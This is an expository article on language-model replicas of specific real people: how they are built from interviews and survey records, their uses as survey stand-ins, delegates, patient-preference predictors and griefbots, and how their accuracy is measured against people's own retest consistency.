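# Language-Model Replicas of Particular People: Building Them, Testing Them and Acting on Them

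## Replicas of particular people: what they are and what they are used for

A replica is a language model set up to answer or act as one particular real person would. Researchers and companies build replicas from interviews, survey answers, private messages and other personal material. They use these replicas to forecast how people will answer a poll, to speak for someone who is busy, to guess what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and to let bereaved people talk to a simulation of the person who died. The field is new and its vocabulary isn't settled, so replicas are also called "digital twins", "generative agents", "digital duplicates" and "AI SIMs".

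*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes replicas of 1,052 American adults, each built from an interview of about two hours with an AI. A synthetic voice read out questions from an existing sociological protocol, such as "Tell me the story of your life." Software transcribed the replies, and a language model decided each time whether to follow up or move on. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Researchers then gave each transcript to another language model, told it to imitate the speaker, and asked it questions the interviewer had not asked. They compared its answers with the person's own answers on a questionnaire. One transcript from the summer of 2024, for instance, does not say whether the speaker has a supervisor at work, but it mentions that the speaker is at school full time. The model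 infers that the speaker probably has no job and so no supervisor.

The person whom a replica imitates is its source person. Whatever material about that person the model receives is the record.

### How a model imitates somebody

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that its predictions come closer to the real text. After training, a user gives the model some text, called a prompt, and the model continues it piece by piece. A prompt can be a single question, or it can contain the transcript of a two-hour interview, an instruction to answer as the interviewee, and then the question. The prompt doesn't change the parameters, so deleting the transcript from it removes the replica and leaves the general-purpose model.

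Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on a smaller, chosen body of text. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) describes the usual version, in which the text is a person's own messages, emails and essays, and the model picks up that person's tone, style and preferences. Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on *other* participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the questions they wanted to predict, then tested it on people it had not seen. This kind of fine-tuning teaches the model how people's records tend to relate to their answers, but the model still needs an individual's record in the prompt to imitate that person.

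Imitating a named individual differs from imitating "a 40-year-old nurse from Ohio". Given only that description, a model can draw only on what its training text suggests about people who fit it, so every 40-year-old nurse in Ohio gets the same replica. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, call a replica of a specific person a detailed individual representation and one based on a general description a coarse representation. They point out that detailed representations can be converted into coarse ones, but not the reverse. For example, a researcher can combine replicas of individual nurses to describe nurses as a group, or regroup the same replicas by income or region, but cannot recover a particular nurse from the generic one. Even with a person's full record in its prompt, a model may still answer as the generic nurse would, and its answers can look plausible when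 it does.

### From invented characters to real people

Griefbots, replicas of the dead for the bereaved to talk with, are the oldest kind. People were building chatbots from a dead person's messages before survey researchers began using replicas, and the ethical literature on "deathbots" goes back at least to 2022.

The academic branch began with invented characters. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 of them in a small simulated town, much like the one in the computer game *The Sims*. Each started from a single written paragraph giving an occupation and some relationships. Software around the language model stored what happened to each character, drew general conclusions from it and planned the character's day. When the researchers gave one character the intention of throwing a Valentine's Day party, the characters passed invitations around for two simulated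 days and several of them turned up. The aim was to make the characters believable in the way that characters in an animated film are. Because none of them was based on a real person, their answers could not be tested for faithfulness to one.

Joon Sung Park, the lead researcher on both projects, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that policy research needs more than that (*AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, 2025). His team therefore interviewed 1,052 people, chosen to resemble the American adult population, and made their replicas public as a study, though not as a product, in November 2024. The team has since rerun the work on a 2026 model and retitled the paper. In the rerun, replicas given both interview and survey material matched 72.8% of people's answers to a long-running national questionnaire. When the same people were asked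 again two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

In 2025 Olivier Toubia's group at Columbia published Twin-2K-500, a dataset made for building replicas, which saved other researchers the cost of collecting their own data. It covers 2,058 Americans who answered four waves of questions. Kinzinger and Hartmann count 279 questions on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences and 40 on prices, as well as a set of classic experiments from behavioural economics.

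Park and two of his co-authors, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, founded a company, Simile, to sell simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth author holds equity in it. Firms often poll potential customers before launching a product, which is slow and expensive, and Simile wants that business, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026). The venture firm Index Ventures led the 100-million-dollar round in February, and Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that acted for Simile, confirms the amount. A second round of 200 million dollars followed on 30 July, according to *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026) by Index Ventures, one of Simile's backers. Daily Research News' *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (2026) gives the company's mission as "to simulate all eight billion people on earth, accurately and honestly".

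Park and colleagues state that they designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before Simile existed but made the revisions afterwards, so the newest figures come from people with a financial stake in replicas working. Simile cannot sell replicas of the 1,052 participants, because Stanford holds the interviews and the participants consented to academic use only. The investment is not evidence that replicas are accurate. Toubia and other makers of the Twin-2K-500 dataset, working in a larger group, tested replicas built from it and concluded in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (2026) that these were not yet "ready for primetime".

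### Four uses, and what each needs

Replicas are most commonly used as survey respondents. A company that wants to know how a thousand customers will react to a price rise can ask a thousand replicas. It can tolerate many wrong answers about individuals if the errors cancel out, but not a wrong average or a sample whose members are a little too alike. Park and colleagues warn that replicas can predict each person well and still understate how much people vary.

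A delegate is a replica allowed to speak, choose or agree on the source person's behalf. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* describes public figures experimenting with versions of themselves that teach, advise and even negotiate for them. A delegate's correct decisions don't cancel out its mistakes. If it accepts a bad contract, the source person is still harmed, even if it would have judged the next nine correctly. So a delegate has to be right about each decision it makes, and when the record gives no basis for an answer, it has to stop and ask the source person, who is available to answer.

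A replica could help others choose treatment for a patient who can no longer choose for herself. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a married woman of 26 who suffers a cardiac arrest and is in a persistent vegetative state six months later. She left no written instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The usual standard in such cases is substituted judgement, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. An older proposal would predict S's choice from a survey of people with similar demographics, which might show that most young women like her would refuse the feeding. Earp and colleagues propose fine-tuning a model on S's own emails, medical records and earlier answers. That model might indicate that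 she would want it.

The proposal was hypothetical in 2024, and the 2026 restatement, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, still describes what the predictor would do "if realized". Such a replica would need to correctly predict one choice in circumstances the person had probably never faced. Earp and colleagues also want it to estimate how sure the patient would have been and how much say the patient would have wanted the family to have. Some critics of the older predictor hold that even a correct guess is not enough if it rests on reasons that were never the patient's own.

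A griefbot appears to have the loosest standard of the four. It needs the dead person's turns of phrase, the family jokes, and enough shared history to keep up a conversation. It hardly needs to predict the person's views on taxation. But recognition by a grieving relative is a poor test of accuracy, because a model can invent a memory in the right voice and the one person who could have corrected it is dead. This becomes a problem when a family begins to treat the griefbot as an authority on what the person would have wanted done with the house.

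### What a person said, did and wants

The record for any of these uses may provide evidence about three separate things: what the person said, what they did, and what they want. Words and actions can be recorded directly, but what the person wants mostly has to be inferred from them.

A smoker may tell an interviewer that he means to quit while his bank statements show that he buys a packet a day. A good replica could predict both his next statement of intent and his next purchase, but those predictions don't determine whether a delegate ordering his groceries should act on what he says or what he buys. The delegate would need something like his considered preference, meaning what he would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter over, and his bank statements don't record that.

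Park and colleagues had participants answer attitude questions and play games for real money, in which they chose how much to share with or entrust to someone else. Adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt improved the replicas' predictions of participants' attitudes but not of their choices in the games. The researchers suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves but not how their values turn into behaviour when something is at stake.

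Records of behaviour can be hard to interpret. Among the sources that Earp and colleagues list for a patient's replica are past treatment decisions, purchases and Facebook "likes". A past refusal of surgery could equally reflect a firm value, the cost or a bad week. Old statements may also no longer represent the person, so Earp and colleagues would let people exclude, say, social media posts from a decade ago. Suppose S once wrote to a friend, after a sad film, that she would never want to live on tubes. The message is good evidence of what she said at 22, but more accurate text prediction won't by itself establish how far it is evidence about the decision her family faces.

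### The quarrel over the word "twin"

The term "digital twin" comes from engineering. NASA formally defined the idea in 2010 for simulations that mirror an air vehicle throughout its life. Annoni and colleagues infer from that usage that a digital twin needs a virtual representation of a physical system and a continuous stream of data that keeps the two in step. A car's dashboard meets both conditions, but even an exact three-dimensional model of the car fails the second if it never updates. By that standard, a replica made from one interview in 2024 is not a digital twin, and it seems hard to make it one without continuing to collect data on the person.

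Annoni and colleagues then ask what else "twin" could mean for a person. They look for strong similarity rather than identity, since twins are two people. On the least demanding reading, which they call behaviourist, people who know the source person cannot reliably tell the replica's output from that person's own. A "representational" twin would also need access to the memories and facts that shaped the person, and would have to act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. The most demanding reading, the "phenomenal" one, adds conscious experience resembling the person's own. They conclude that current systems do not qualify as twins on any of the three readings.

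Annoni and colleagues' case on the first reading does not fully support their conclusion. It relies heavily on one experiment, in which a model fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings produced four answers to each of ten questions that Dennett had also answered. Experts on his work and readers of a philosophy blog could largely pick out Dennett's own answers. Yet Earp and colleagues cite the same experiment as a success, with outputs "convincingly similar" to Dennett's. Both descriptions can be true, since readers may do much better than chance and still often be fooled. The experiment also tested only one philosopher and one model, and models have improved a great deal since. Two general points give Annoni and colleagues better support. The record of a person always has gaps, which the model fills with generic guesses, and the replica does not change as the person does.

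The second reading raises a problem that better imitation would not remove. Annoni and colleagues imagine a replica of the philosopher Derek Parfit that correctly says he enjoyed photography, but says so because many men like him did. His real reason might have been his trips to Venice. The difference is harmless in a market survey, but it could matter a lot for S, because the personalised predictor was meant to replace predictions based on what women of 26 generally choose. Annoni and colleagues also think current models almost certainly lack consciousness. Survey researchers don't need a replica to be conscious, but griefbot companies do market something close to consciousness, and one that Annoni and colleagues quote promises that a customer's "essence lives on in perpetuity".

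Annoni and colleagues fear that the label "twin" will lead relatives at a bedside to defer to something that sounds like the patient, even when the relatives know better. To show that metaphors can move opinion, they cite an experiment in which describing crime as a "virus" or as a "predator" shifted people's preferred policies. They describe no test of the word "twin" on users, and say that such work would be valuable.

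Others object that "twin" is too weak a term. Cristina Voinea, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and Brian Earp argued in 2025 that a twin is a closely related but different individual, whereas these systems are meant to simulate the person themselves. They proposed "AI SIM", short for AI simulation of an individual mind. In *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*, Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen replied with a scale running from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues prefer "digital duplicates", which they apply to living people, the recently dead and historical figures.

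The most modest description is role-play, which Annoni and colleagues take from work by Murray Shanahan and others and regard as promising. Park described his own system to Stanford HAI in the same way, saying that the model "is trying to role-play as the person it just interviewed". The word "replica" does little harm if it means an imitation made from a limited record, whose likeness somebody still has to check, but it is no safer than "twin" if it suggests a copy of the person.

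## Collecting the record and building the replica

Building a replica requires deciding what to collect about the source person and how to give it to the model. Researchers mostly judge both choices by how often the replica's answers match the person's on questions whose answers they kept out of the record.

### The Stanford interview

Park and colleagues borrowed their questions from the American Voices Project, whose interviewers spend about three hours with each member of a national sample. They wanted an outside script so that the interview wouldn't lean towards what they planned to test. To fit it into two hours, they cut the quick-fire questions about household spending and some about life during the Covid pandemic. That left 99 questions, each with a time limit, such as 625 seconds for the participant's life story, 310 for political views and 15 for the highest school grade or degree.

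GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, chose the follow-up questions. If someone answered a question about her job with "I am a dentist", the software moved on. If someone said he was born in New Hampshire and enjoyed nature there, it might ask which trails he liked as a child. A separate prompt summarized the conversation in short notes (born in New Hampshire, probably spent a lot of time outdoors), and GPT-4o wrote its next question from those notes and the last 5,000 characters of transcript. It was not given the full transcript because models of that period missed details in very long prompts.

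The software asked roughly 82 follow-up questions per interview. Transcripts averaged 6,491 words with a standard deviation of 2,541, so a fairly talkative participant left about twice as much material as a fairly quiet one. Each participant received $60 for the interview and the surveys, games and experiments that followed, and another $30 for returning two weeks later to repeat everything except the interview. The team had first run 35 pilot interviews, ten of them with human interviewers. Replicas made from the human-led and software-led pilot interviews predicted survey answers equally well, though 35 interviews are too few to rule out a modest difference.

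Interviews like these are hard to anonymise. Software replaced the participants' names with pseudonyms, but a person who describes a home town, an illness and a former boss may still be recognisable. The consent form warned participants about this, and the team promised to honour removal requests for 25 years.

### The Columbia questionnaires

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe collecting Twin-2K-500 through web forms rather than interviews. Participants answered 500 questions in three weekly waves from late January 2025, and a fourth wave two weeks later repeated 88 of them. The full study took 145 minutes on average and paid 37 dollars. Of the 2,509 people who finished the first wave, nearly one in five dropped out before the end.

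Besides the usual five traits, the personality questions cover anxiety, depression, empathy, thrift, the wish to own few things and the wish to have open questions settled. The cognitive tests include logic puzzles and a financial literacy quiz. The economic questions measure patience, attitudes to risk and willingness to share money with a stranger. In the price questions, participants choose whether to buy products at random prices. Only a few items require free-text answers. The full record of one participant's questions and answers runs to about 128,000 characters, according to *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*. Much of that is the wording of the questions and answer options, which is nearly the same for every participant.

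Toubia and his co-authors split each participant's data into three files. The first holds the answers that go into the replica. The second holds the person's first answers to the 88 test questions, and the third holds their answers to the same questions in the fourth wave, which show how consistent the person is. Anyone building a replica can copy this arrangement, which makes it difficult to include a test answer in the prompt by accident.

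### Records that already exist

Few organisations can pay for two hours of everyone's time. Kinzinger and Hartmann therefore built replicas from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984 and wasn't designed for this purpose. From its 2023 wave they took 949 questions per person, on subjects such as work, health, migration, housing and income. They gave the models 38 demographic answers and up to 728 others, reserved 183 for testing, and built replicas of 500 participants. The data licence didn't allow them to use commercial models on outside servers, so they ran three smaller open models on a single graphics processor. Their best combination scored 78.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, so the score can't be compared directly with Stanford's, which counts exact matches.

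Two features of the design made the replicas' task a little easier than the one a company would face. First, Kinzinger and Hartmann split the questions at random, so a replica predicting one answer about a person's job had usually received several others about the same job. Second, the panel, which they present as a stand-in for the customer databases and loyalty schemes that firms already own, contains survey answers. A loyalty scheme mostly contains purchases, and no replica in the study used purchase records.

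A person's own speech and writing are another source. The Stanford interviews are recorded speech, though researchers chose the topics. Messages and emails are closer to everyday life, and they are usually all that remains of someone who has died. Length and candour matter a good deal. Park and colleagues also asked each participant to write a short paragraph introducing themselves to a stranger. Replicas built from those paragraphs did no better than replicas built from five demographic facts, probably because people introducing themselves mention their age, family and hobbies and leave out most of what the survey covers. The Stanford team suggests adding observations of behaviour to interviews but has not yet done so. It points to a 2025 project, partly by the same researchers, in which a model used a consenting person's everyday computer activity to predict what that person would do later.

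### From record to prompt

The simplest way to use a record is to put all of it in the prompt. The current Stanford system begins with a standing instruction to simulate a specific survey respondent and answer "exactly as this person would". The record follows in labelled blocks, then up to four questions with their answer options, and a template that forces the model to repeat one of the options word for word. Grouping the questions avoids resending a two-hour interview for each one. When the record includes survey answers, the software removes the person's answers to the questions in the current group.

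The first version, from 2024, ran on GPT-4o and used two extra steps. Before any questioning, the researchers had the model write "expert reflections" on each participant, short notes from the viewpoint of several social sciences, which they added to the record. The replica then reasoned through the answer options one at a time before choosing. The current version runs on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's 2026 model, and omits both steps because they no longer helped. In a trial on 64 participants, the old step-by-step prompt cost 2.8 times as much as the plain one and was no more accurate. With the same interviews, accuracy on the General Social Survey (GSS), the national questionnaire that Stanford uses as its main test, rose from 65.6% to 69.4%.

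A builder can also summarise the record or select parts of it before giving it to the model. The remaining option, fine-tuning, needs the most data. Training an open model on other participants' records and answers raised its GSS accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%, but someone building a single replica rarely has a thousand other people's answers to train on.

### What length and format buy

The Stanford figures show what different records are worth on the same 150 GSS questions.

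| What the replica received | GSS accuracy |
|---|---|
| The participant's own short paragraph | 59.7% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview with 80% removed | 67.1% |
| Bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Full interview | 69.4% |
| Full interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |

A fifth of the transcript, about 1,300 words, gives roughly three-quarters of the improvement that the full interview gives over demographics. Park and colleagues deleted material at random from two-hour interviews, so what remained still came from all over the person's life. In a real 24-minute interview, someone would have to decide in advance which subjects to skip, so the result doesn't show that a 24-minute interview is nearly as good as a two-hour one.

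Adding survey answers to the interview improves a replica more than the last 80% of the interview does, seemingly because the interview leaves many survey topics uncovered. For 200 participants, the team had a model check whether the transcript contained the answer to each GSS question. It found a stated answer for about one question in ten and a stated or implied answer for 41%. Stated or implied answers covered 70% of questions about facts and behaviour but only about a quarter of those about political and moral attitudes. Accordingly, interview replicas did better than survey replicas on work, religion and well-being, but worse on attitudes. Asking about a person's politics is therefore a better way to predict them than collecting an extra hour of life story.

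The German panel suggests a slower start. Kinzinger and Hartmann added questions in four equal batches, beginning with those on which people differ most. They measured this with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

Here k is the number of answer options and pᵢ is the share of people who chose option i. A yes-or-no question that splits the population in half scores 1. If 99% of people say yes, it scores about 0.08, because we learn very little about a person from their answer. Averaged across all models and formats, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the full record than with demographics alone. The first batch did not improve accuracy, and most of the gain came from the second and third. The German replicas started from 38 demographic answers rather than Stanford's five, which may explain some of the difference.

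When Kinzinger and Hartmann added questions in random order instead of ranking them by entropy, they could not distinguish the results. Entropy measures how well a question separates people in general, but such a question may be unrelated to the one the replica must answer. The researchers did not try selecting evidence separately for each test question, which would be more natural.

Results on summaries conflict. *Funhouse mirrors* replaced the 128,000-character record with a summary of about 13,000 characters and found that replicas performed "very similarly". The summary kept test scores but dropped the individual answers behind them. It also added percentile ranks, so the model could see, for example, that someone was more extraverted than 80% of participants, which it could not have worked out from the original 44 answers. The similar performance is weak evidence that the summary kept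 the useful information, because even the full record barely improved average accuracy over demographics in that study, and two versions of a record will perform alike if the model makes little use of either.

Toubia and colleagues had earlier found a small loss on the same dataset, with 70.1% for a summary against 71.7% for the full text. In Germany, replicas given raw questions and answers as a dialogue beat replicas given a portrait for all three models at full length, by between 0.3 and almost ten percentage points. Those models were small, and the portraits were in prose. A summary seems fairly safe with a strong model if it preserves definite answers and scores, but risky with a weak one. Nobody has yet varied both the model and the style of summary on one set of people.

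A summary's content may matter more than its length. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model rewrite each of 100 Twin-2K-500 records as a three-part profile. One part covers who the person is and what they know and believe, another how they reason, and the last what they value, including their budget, their patience and the prices they have accepted. These profiles beat the raw record by 1.27 percentage points on one small model and 1.19 on another. Most of the gain came from adding the part on values to the other two. Neither adding the part on reasoning nor letting the summarising model speculate more boldly about the person brought a significant overall gain.

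These effects are small and come mainly from the price questions, which make up a third of the score. When Ye and colleagues gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, only the overall advantage on one of the two models remained significant. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a person's past answers about what they would pay are a better guide to their next purchase than an essay on their thinking style.

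### Sounding like someone and choosing like them

A record usually holds far more evidence of how a person talks than of how they decide. Every sentence of an interview shows the speaker's vocabulary, rhythm and habits of hedging, but a particular dilemma may come up once or not at all. So a model can learn the speaker's manner from almost any page, and its generic guesses about choices the record doesn't cover can still sound like the speaker.

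Tests of voice would not catch this. When a reader in the Dennett experiment mistook one of the model's answers for Dennett's, that answer may have defended a position he did not take in his own reply. The score therefore measures how well the text passes as his, not how often the model reached his conclusions.

For the Stanford summaries, a model turned each interview into bullet points that kept the facts and removed the participant's way of speaking. Replicas built from these summaries scored only 0.7 percentage points lower on the GSS than those built from the full interviews, so almost everything useful for predicting those answers was in the content. A replica can therefore predict someone's answers quite well without any sample of how they speak. Style may still matter for other tasks, since a replica ticking boxes on a questionnaire has no opportunity to use it.

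Longer records did not improve the replicas' predictions in the money games, which are a harsher test. No participant said in the interview how they would play any of the games, and a model searching 200 transcripts found some basis for a guess in only 5.5% of cases. Replicas with the full interview and survey answers missed the participants' choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replicas with only demographics missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. The longer record would presumably still have made a much better impersonation, because it contained thousands of words of the person's own speech.

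Kinzinger and Hartmann also cite work by Marcel Binz and colleagues, who found that giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individual behaviour in a large collection of psychology experiments. None of these studies scored the same replicas on both voice and decisions, so it is unclear how often a replica that sounds like a person also predicts that person's decisions accurately. For now, anyone who needs a replica to predict decisions should test it on decisions.

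### A build for one person

Suppose Ruth, who owns a garden centre, wants a replica that predicts which supplier offers she would accept. Before anyone interviews her, a colleague writes a test of 100 questions with fixed answer options. Most of the questions describe an offer with a price, a quantity and a delivery date. Ruth takes the test once, and again two weeks later to show how consistent her answers are. Her interviewer does not see the questions.

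The record then needs material relevant to the job. A shortened life-story interview is useful, because a bad debt in 2009 may explain a lot about how Ruth buys. But the Stanford and German results both suggest that breadth and relevance matter more than hours of talk, so the builder should also collect a questionnaire on money, risk and patience, and a list of real offers she accepted or refused, with her reasons where she remembers them. Ruth, and her suppliers if their emails are included, should strike out anything they don't want a model to receive.

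Choosing what to hold back for the test takes more care. The test should use the most recent real offers, since the replica will have to deal with future ones. Any email in which Ruth mentions how she answered those offers has to come out of the record. Near-duplicates between the record and the test have to be removed too. Park and colleagues compared every GSS question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs, and dropped 27 GSS questions that nearly repeated interview questions. If they had kept those, the interview replicas would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

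Related questions can leak answers even when their wording differs. One GSS question is whether sex before marriage is wrong, and another is whether it is wrong for teenagers of 14 to 16, so a replica that has the first answer has a strong hint about the second. The Stanford team therefore also ran a version that withheld the whole section of the survey around each test question. For Ruth, the builder could leave every offer of one kind, such as garden furniture, out of the record and see how the replica handles goods for which it has no precedent. A few plain factual questions would help check that the model is reading the record at all. It is also useful to include a few questions that the record cannot answer, with "cannot tell" among the options.

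The current Stanford layout is a sensible default for the prompt. It has a short instruction, the full record in labelled blocks, a few questions at a time and fixed answer options. The builder cannot tell from Ruth's results alone whether a summary would work better. If the replica gets 70 of 100 questions right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about 9 points either way. The formats above mostly differ by only one or two points. The choice of format therefore has to be based on studies of many people, but Ruth's test can reveal a large failure, such as a replica that does no better with her record than without it.

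The builder should also hold back about 30 of the 100 questions until the end. If the builder reads the replica's wrong answers, rewrites the prompt and tests again on the same questions, the replica is being fitted to the test. With only one source person, the builder can't check the result on anyone else.

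## Scoring a replica against the person's own consistency

Suppose a replica matches 70 of a person's 100 survey answers. How good that score is depends partly on how many of those answers the person would give again. Someone may answer "very happy" one day and "pretty happy" two weeks later although nothing in her life has changed, and a replica can't be expected to predict that. Researchers therefore ask the same people the same questions twice, and compare the replica's score with the share of answers the people repeat.

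### Retest agreement and normalised accuracy

Retest agreement is the share of questions that people answer the same way both times. Normalised accuracy divides the replica's score by it:

normalised accuracy = replica's accuracy / retest agreement

Accuracy here means the share of the person's first answers that the replica matches. If a person repeats 80 of 100 answers when asked again and the replica matches 68, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. At 100%, the replica would match as many of the first answers as the person's second answers do.

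People change their answers because they misread a question, tick the wrong box, have no settled opinion, or really do change their minds. Retest agreement doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and it also depends on how long the researchers wait before asking again. Park and colleagues waited two weeks, which they considered too short for many attitudes to change. They compared their participants' consistency on 131 questions with reliability estimates that Hout and Hastings had made from panels questioned every two years. Their own participants were more consistent on 108 of the questions.

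A longer wait before the retest would probably raise the normalised accuracy of the same replicas. The interview replicas matched 69.4% of participants' answers, and participants matched 79.5% of their own, which gives a normalised accuracy of 87%. If participants had come back after two years and matched only 70%, the same replicas would have scored 99%. A confusingly worded questionnaire would have a similar effect. A normalised figure therefore means little without the retest agreement and the interval between the two surveys.

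### The design of the 1,052-person study

A survey firm recruited the Stanford participants from an opt-in online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round in the summer of 2024, and 1,052 of them finished the second. People who come back for a second round may be more careful than those who don't, in which case the general public's consistency would be below 79.5%. The sample also missed its quotas for education and party. Only 2.3% of the participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and 35% were Democrats, against a target of 27%.

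After the interview, participants completed the core of the GSS and a personality questionnaire. The researchers had publicly registered their main measures in advance, including normalised accuracy, but they added the replicas that use survey answers later.

The GSS core supplied 177 questions with fixed answer options. The team removed 27 because the interview asked nearly the same thing, which left 150. GPT-4.1 flagged 24 of the 27. One was whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up, which the interviewer asked in almost identical words. The researchers then checked the pairs of GSS and interview questions the model had been unsure about and found two more, and a hired coder who classified 500 pairs found another. Most of the 27 concern plain facts such as sex, race, marital status and parents' education. The team also removed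 party identification, as well as star sign, because the interviewer asks for a date of birth.

The team made five replicas of every participant, each from a different record compared in the previous section: demographic facts (ideology, party, race, gender and age), the participant's own paragraph, survey answers (including the personality questionnaire), the interview, and the interview and survey answers combined. All five replicas ran on the same model with the same instructions, so differences between their scores come from the records.

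### The 85% headline and its revision

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the first version of the paper, appeared in 2024. It reported that interview replicas reproduced participants' GSS answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues repeated the figure when they introduced their own dataset, and it is still the one people tend to quote about replicas.

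The 85% figure is now out of date. The retitled 2026 rerun with Claude Opus 5.5 reports plain accuracy beside retest agreement in its main text and gives normalised accuracy only in the supplement, where the old GPT-4o interview replicas score 83%. The drop probably comes from leaving out the 27 overlapping questions, which the researchers had originally planned to keep.

The supplement reports a normalised accuracy of 88% for the new interview replicas. The researchers divide each replica's score by that person's own retest agreement and then average the ratios. Dividing the average score by the average retest agreement gives 87% instead. The difference is trivial here but large for personality.

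### How much the common answer scores

The most useful comparison in the paper is with a common-answer baseline, which uses no replica. For each question, it predicts that every participant will give the most common answer. These predictions are right 59.3% of the time, compared with 35% for random guessing.

Anybody with a table of the most popular answers can reach a normalised accuracy of 75%, which is the accuracy of those answers divided by retest agreement. A reader who hears that a replica is "87% as accurate as the person" will probably imagine a scale that starts at zero, or at least at guessing, rather than at 75%.

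A better measure is how far the replica gets from the common answer towards the person's own consistency:

share of the gap closed = (replica − common answer) / (retest agreement − common answer)

For the interview replica this is (69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), which is 10.1 / 20.2, or 50%.

| Basis of the prediction | GSS accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
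| Common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic replica shows the problem most clearly. It uses five facts about a person and one of the strongest language models available, yet it closes only 5% of the gap between guessing the common answer and matching the person's own consistency, even though its score of 76% suggests a fairly good likeness. Replicas built from interview and survey records close two-thirds of the gap, which is a substantial result for a system that never saw anyone's answer to the question it was predicting.

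The common answer is arguably an unfair baseline, because finding it requires surveying the participants, and people often use replicas to avoid a survey. Park and colleagues partly deal with this by taking the most common answers from the public 2022 GSS instead. Those were right 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions that allowed the comparison, so a free two-year-old survey does almost as well as surveying the participants. A replica has an advantage on new questions that no old survey covers, such as one about a product that doesn't exist yet. Even then, the common answer is useful for judging a replica in a test, because it shows how much of the score someone could have got without knowing anything about the person.

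For each GSS question, the researchers also used an ordinary statistical method, training a set of decision trees to predict a participant's answer from their demographics, personality and other GSS answers. When trained on about 840 other people's answers, the trees were right 72.6% of the time, matching the combined replica and beating the survey replica by 3.3 percentage points. With 200 people's answers, they were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the interview replica. So a company may not need a language model if it can ask a few hundred people its question and already has survey answers from the rest. The replicas' advantage is that they don't need anyone's answers to that question.

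### Who and when

Replicas predict some groups of people more accurately than others. Across seven groups from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups was 7.9 points for the demographic replica and 5.2 points for the combined replica. Participants' own consistency also differed by 5.2 points between the most and least consistent groups. By race, the gap was 3.6 points for the interview replica's accuracy and 3.7 points for participants' own consistency. Part of what looks like a model's bias against a group could therefore be that its members give less repeatable answers. The similar gaps don't prove this, because the group that replicas predict worst may not be the least consistent one.

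All the scores above use people's first-round answers. Against the same people's second-round answers, the combined replica's score falls from 72.8% to 70.7% and the survey replica's from 69.3% to 67.7%, while the interview replica's falls by less than a point. A likely reason is that the survey answers in the record come from the same sitting as the answers under test, so being irritable that day or clicking quickly through the "agree" column affected both. The second-round scores are therefore the better guide for predicting what people will say next month, and on those scores adding survey answers to the interview raises the score by 2.2 points rather than 3.3.

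### Personality scores

The personality questionnaire has 44 short statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. Averaging the ratings gives a score for each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. When a replica that had been given survey answers had to predict one trait, the researchers removed every statement about that trait from its record.

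They first compared the pattern of the five scores by correlating each person's real scores with the replica's, where 1 means the highs and lows match perfectly. The correlation averaged 0.73 for the demographic replica, 0.82 for the survey replica, 0.83 for the interview replica and 0.86 for the combined one. Participants' own two sets of scores correlated at 0.95.

These correlations overstate how accurate the replicas are, for much the same reason as before. If most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, a replica that reproduces only this tendency will get much of each person's pattern of scores right. A stricter test takes one trait at a time and checks, for example, whether the replicas of more extraverted people also score higher on extraversion. Averaged over the five traits, this correlation is 0.56 for the interview replicas and 0.86 for people's own retest.

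Predicting the sample's average score for everyone is off by an average of 0.65 points on the five-point scale, and so is the demographic replica. The interview replica is off by 0.57, the survey replica by 0.49 and the combined replica by 0.47, while people's own scores differ from their earlier ones by 0.30. The combined replica therefore closes 51% of the gap between the error from predicting the average and the difference between people's own scores, and the interview replica closes only 23%. An interview probably shows that someone is more anxious than outgoing but gives little indication of whether she would tick 3 or 4, whereas her answers to other statements show how she uses such scales.

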